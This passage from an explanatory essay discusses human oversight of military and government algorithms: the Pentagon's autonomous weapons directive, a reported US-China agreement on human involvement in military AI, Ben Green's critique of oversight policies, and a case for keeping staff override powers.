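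The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but not software that only proposes targets for an officer to approve.

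The United States and China have made only general statements. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. On its face, the American version would permit an officer to spend 20 seconds on a target, since the officer would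 still be involved in the decision.

### Green's criticism and the case for keeping the rules

In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some told officials to use their discretion, and others required human input to be "meaningful". He argued that all of them assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly cannot do. Such policies can do harm by making a faulty tool seem safe enough to adopt and by moving the blame from the agency and its supplier to the official who uses it. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

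Green wants institutions to be responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. For example, a county that wanted a bail tool might test its judges on 200 old cases, with errors planted in the tool's scores for 20 of them. If the judges caught only 6 of the 20 errors, the county could not present their review as a safeguard. It would have to improve the review, find another safeguard or do without the tool.

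This would put the responsibility on the people who choose the tool and set the workload. It suits courts and welfare offices better than armies, which won't publish how they select targets. A committee of legislators could still examine the armies' evidence in private. Planted errors can't show whether a judge who accepts a score will weigh the defendant's liberty fairly. Voters can also approve an unjust tool, especially if it mainly affects people they don't care about.

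Green's evidence is a good reason not to rely on oversight alone, but it doesn't show that governments should repeal the rules. People sometimes catch disastrous errors, as the officers did when they rechecked the report on the Chinese ship. A legal power to override also protects the official who wants to use it. Without one, a nurse could lose her job for overriding the software to keep a patient in hospital. And a defendant whose circumstances were left out of the tool's calculation needs someone who can listen to him and has the power to act on what he says.

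Governments can keep the power of staff to override a system without treating that power as proof that the system is safe. The law could presume that an agency is responsible for a harmful decision unless the agency can show that the person who approved it had the knowledge, time and authority to refuse. An agency that gave its staff one minute per case would have to show in court that one minute was enough.
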